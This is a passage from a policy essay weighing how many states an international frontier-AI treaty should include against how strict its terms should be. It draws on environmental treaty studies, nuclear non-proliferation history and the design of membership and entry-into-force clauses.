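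The fifth country would prefer to stay out and benefit from the others' cuts. Gilligan prevents this by assuming that a refusal by any invited state blocks the treaty until the next round of talks, which he acknowledges is a limitation. His model is therefore a good reply to Downs and colleagues' worry about weaker terms, but not to Barrett's worry about free-riding.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) ran the largest statistical test of this question in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* They recorded the features of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted the ratifications of each up to 2006. Their model controls for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open to new members.

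| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications, compared with treaties without it |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No clear difference |
| Enforcement | No clear difference |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |

Precise targets seem to discourage countries from joining, which supports the dilution argument. The results for monitoring and enforcement are more encouraging, but Bernauer and colleagues warn that many of these clauses may have little force. They recorded only whether a clause existed, so a strict inspection system counted the same as a token one. The sample also leaves out treaties that negotiators failed to finish, which probably include some of the deepest proposals.

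The figure for assistance to developing countries is very large, and part of it may reflect other differences between the treaties. Still, poorer countries, which are most of the world's states, plausibly join more readily when they get help with the cost.

Research on trade offers more support for a trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge argue in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* that the world trade system did less to increase trade as it gained members, because its members made decisions by consensus. Chacha and Nussipov find in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups initially negotiate shallower deals because their members want different things. They expect the problem to disappear in follow-up agreements.

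These studies suggest that the number of members matters less than whether all must accept the same terms and whether each can block a decision. But trade and pollution agreements are imperfect guides to AI agreements, because a state that cheats on them usually does limited harm.

### What nuclear arms control suggests

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and states without them have influenced the rules in several ways. In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that the UN General Assembly act to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The great powers gave him little support and he withdrew the proposal, but Ireland later proposed new versions. In 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty in which nuclear states would promise not to hand over control of their weapons and other states would promise not to make or acquire any.

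The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, centres on the same two promises. Ireland was the first country to sign it. Aiken could not force the superpowers to negotiate, and they did so largely because each had come to fear the spread of nuclear weapons. But the Irish resolution gave them a starting text that nearly every government had already approved.

#### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

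The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967 that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Non-nuclear states wanted more in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. They obtained an article committing all members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and stronger language on access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty would also last only 25 years at first, with a review conference every five years.

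In exchange, the non-nuclear members accepted international inspections, which the treaty did not require of the nuclear powers. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) attributes their acceptance of such an intrusive system to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty now has about 190 members. Despite this breadth, it required a real commitment from several members, including Sweden, that had seriously considered building a bomb. For many others it was shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure, because they would never have built one even without it. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing one. The nuclear members promised to negotiate disarmament but set no deadline, and they still have thousands of warheads.

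A smaller membership doesn't necessarily make an agreement work better. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the fleets of five powers. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. The United States, for example, built two aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000.

#### Sweden's seismic work

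A ban on nuclear tests needs a way to detect underground explosions. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Seismometers can record the shaking from a distant explosion, but scientists must distinguish it from the shaking caused by an earthquake.

Sweden gave up its own nuclear weapons research later in the 1960s and invested in solving this problem. It opened a seismic observatory at Hagfors in 1969. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientific experts on Sweden's initiative, and Swedish scientists chaired it for two decades. The group planned a worldwide network and ran international trials of it.

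When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s, they could build on this work. The treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring network operates and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Sweden had no control over whether the nuclear powers would stop testing, but it made it much harder for them to argue that a ban could not be verified.

#### The ban that no nuclear state joined

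In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons completely. Ireland was again among the sponsors. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations and none has joined. The treaty came into force in 2021 and has more than 70 members.

This treaty's terms go much further than the NPT's, but they have required little change because its members had already given up nuclear weapons. Its supporters hope to make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier bans did for landmines, which could take decades. An AI treaty without the United States and China might have the same problem. It could prevent new frontier projects among its members, but it would not restrict the labs that now pose most of the risk.

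#### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A promise not to build them was therefore valuable to the superpowers, and the countries that made it could ask for concessions. Very few non-frontier states could build a frontier AI model soon, so a similar promise from them is less valuable. They would have to bargain with other things, such as chipmaking equipment or sites for data centres.

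AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Making a bomb requires rare materials and large, specialised plants, and seismometers can detect a test. A training run looks much like other heavy computing from outside, and a thief can copy a finished model. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, but companies sell millions of them for ordinary commercial use.

AI may also leave less time for negotiation than nuclear weapons did. A decade passed between Aiken's first proposal and the signing of the NPT. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds a year, as one estimate suggests, it would fall about 59,000-fold in a decade. The trend may not last that long, but the limits in a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would probably be out of date by the time it was signed.

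### Designs that seek both depth and breadth

An agreement can start with a small core and admit others later. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends that the twenty or so largest emitters negotiate on climate without the rest of the UN. A core for frontier AI could be even smaller, but it would have to include the countries where the labs are. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's use of the chemicals it covered.

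A small core of members also has to worry about outside countries catching up. Finke considers a limit on training runs signed by China and the members of NATO. If an outsider acquired enough chips to match the members, they might want to leave quickly, so he suggests a notice period for withdrawal of only four months, about the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. New countries would therefore have to be able to join quickly too.

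There is also a case for starting with many members and weak commitments. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, loose and short-lived agreements leave countries better off than narrow, strict and long-lasting ones. Starting this way seems reasonable for sharing incident reports. It is riskier for limits on dangerous training, because one disaster while the limits are still weak could be irreversible.

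Tiered duties avoid Gilligan's trade-off because they let an agreement demand more of some members than of others. States with frontier labs could be required to mandate testing and enforce limits on training. States with large data centres could be required to register clusters and admit inspectors, and all members could agree to report incidents and refuse to become havens. Separate terms take more negotiation, according to Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, but identical terms waste incentives on countries that would have joined for less.

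Tiers can also drive away the states with the heaviest duties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change set emission targets only for richer countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that placed no new limits on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. In an AI agreement, the same limits would probably have to apply to American and Chinese labs from the start. It would also help to base the tiers on what is currently happening in each country, so that a country that acquired a frontier lab would move to the stricter tier automatically. The NPT, by contrast, recognizes as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a weapon before 1967.

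The 20% rule in Conjecture and ControlAI's proposed treaty is a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have joined. Almost all environmental treaties have one, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). *Endogenous minimum participation in international environment* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) uses a model to explain why countries that are tempted to free-ride might still bind themselves with such a clause.

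The 20-state example shows the limits of such a clause. If the treaty required all 20 states to join and one refused, the other 19 could still gain 14.5 each by going ahead. They would be tempted to rewrite the clause, and if they did, the state that refused would get 19. That state would join only if it believed the others would rather have no treaty than one without it.

What an entry-into-force clause counts may matter more than how high it sets the threshold. The comprehensive test ban gives each of 44 named countries a veto over its entry into force. The NPT needed ratification by only three named nuclear powers and 40 other countries. The Montreal Protocol required eleven ratifications from countries that together used at least two-thirds of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could count computing power in the same way. The latest estimates put 72% of the AI compute added since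 2022 in the United States and 10% in China. On those figures, a threshold above 90% would be impossible to meet without both countries. The treaty could not bind either one until the other joined, but either could keep it from taking effect. By contrast, the 20% rule counts shares of world GDP and population, which measure political weight more than control over dangerous AI.

The most promising design may be to reserve some benefits for members that comply. In the 20-state example, an outsider that joins pays 4.5 and gains 1, leaving it 3.5 worse off. A members-only benefit worth more than 3.5 would make joining worthwhile for every state, whatever the others did. Barrett credits this kind of incentive for the Montreal Protocol's near-universal membership, since members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Bernauer and colleagues' figures for assistance also support this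 approach.

An AI agreement could attract members by offering advanced chips, reliable access to models or help with defences against misuse. Suppliers would have to refuse these to outsiders, and the nuclear precedent is discouraging. In 2008, after American lobbying, the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from the rule that importers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India had never joined the NPT, so countries that had given up the bomb to get such technology could reasonably doubt that they had gained anything by doing so.

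### The objection to rules made by a few

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that a few countries and companies are setting the direction of AI and its rules, while most of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean has little say. They describe how European and OECD rules have gained influence without most countries in these regions taking part.

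This objection is weaker when a small group limits only itself. If the United States and China restrained their own labs, people in Ghana or Peru would be safer and give up little, much like the outsiders in Barrett's model. They might wait longer for useful new models, but they would probably still benefit overall. The objection is much stronger when the group restricts what other countries may buy or build, because those countries then have a real grievance, even if the restriction makes everyone safer.

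Resentment of unequal terms can also make a treaty less effective. India refused to join the NPT partly because the treaty permanently divided the world into countries that could keep nuclear weapons and countries that could not. India also had security concerns about China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. But the unequal terms gave Indian governments a respectable argument for staying out, and India tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998.

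Asking every country to approve the first draft would be slow and would give each one a chance to block it. A small group of founding members could instead publish its draft early, share the test results behind each restriction, let later members propose changes, and set a date for reviewing the rules with them. The founding members would lose some control, which they may resist if they expect newcomers to ask for weaker limits. As a safeguard, the agreement could let later members change the benefits and voting rules by majority but require the founding members' consent to loosen a safety limit.

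Any promise made to the other countries would also have to be specific. The nuclear powers' open-ended commitment to negotiate disarmament helped keep the NPT together for decades, but frustration with it led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A promise of "fair access" to AI could cause similar resentment unless the treaty stated how much access members would get and by when.
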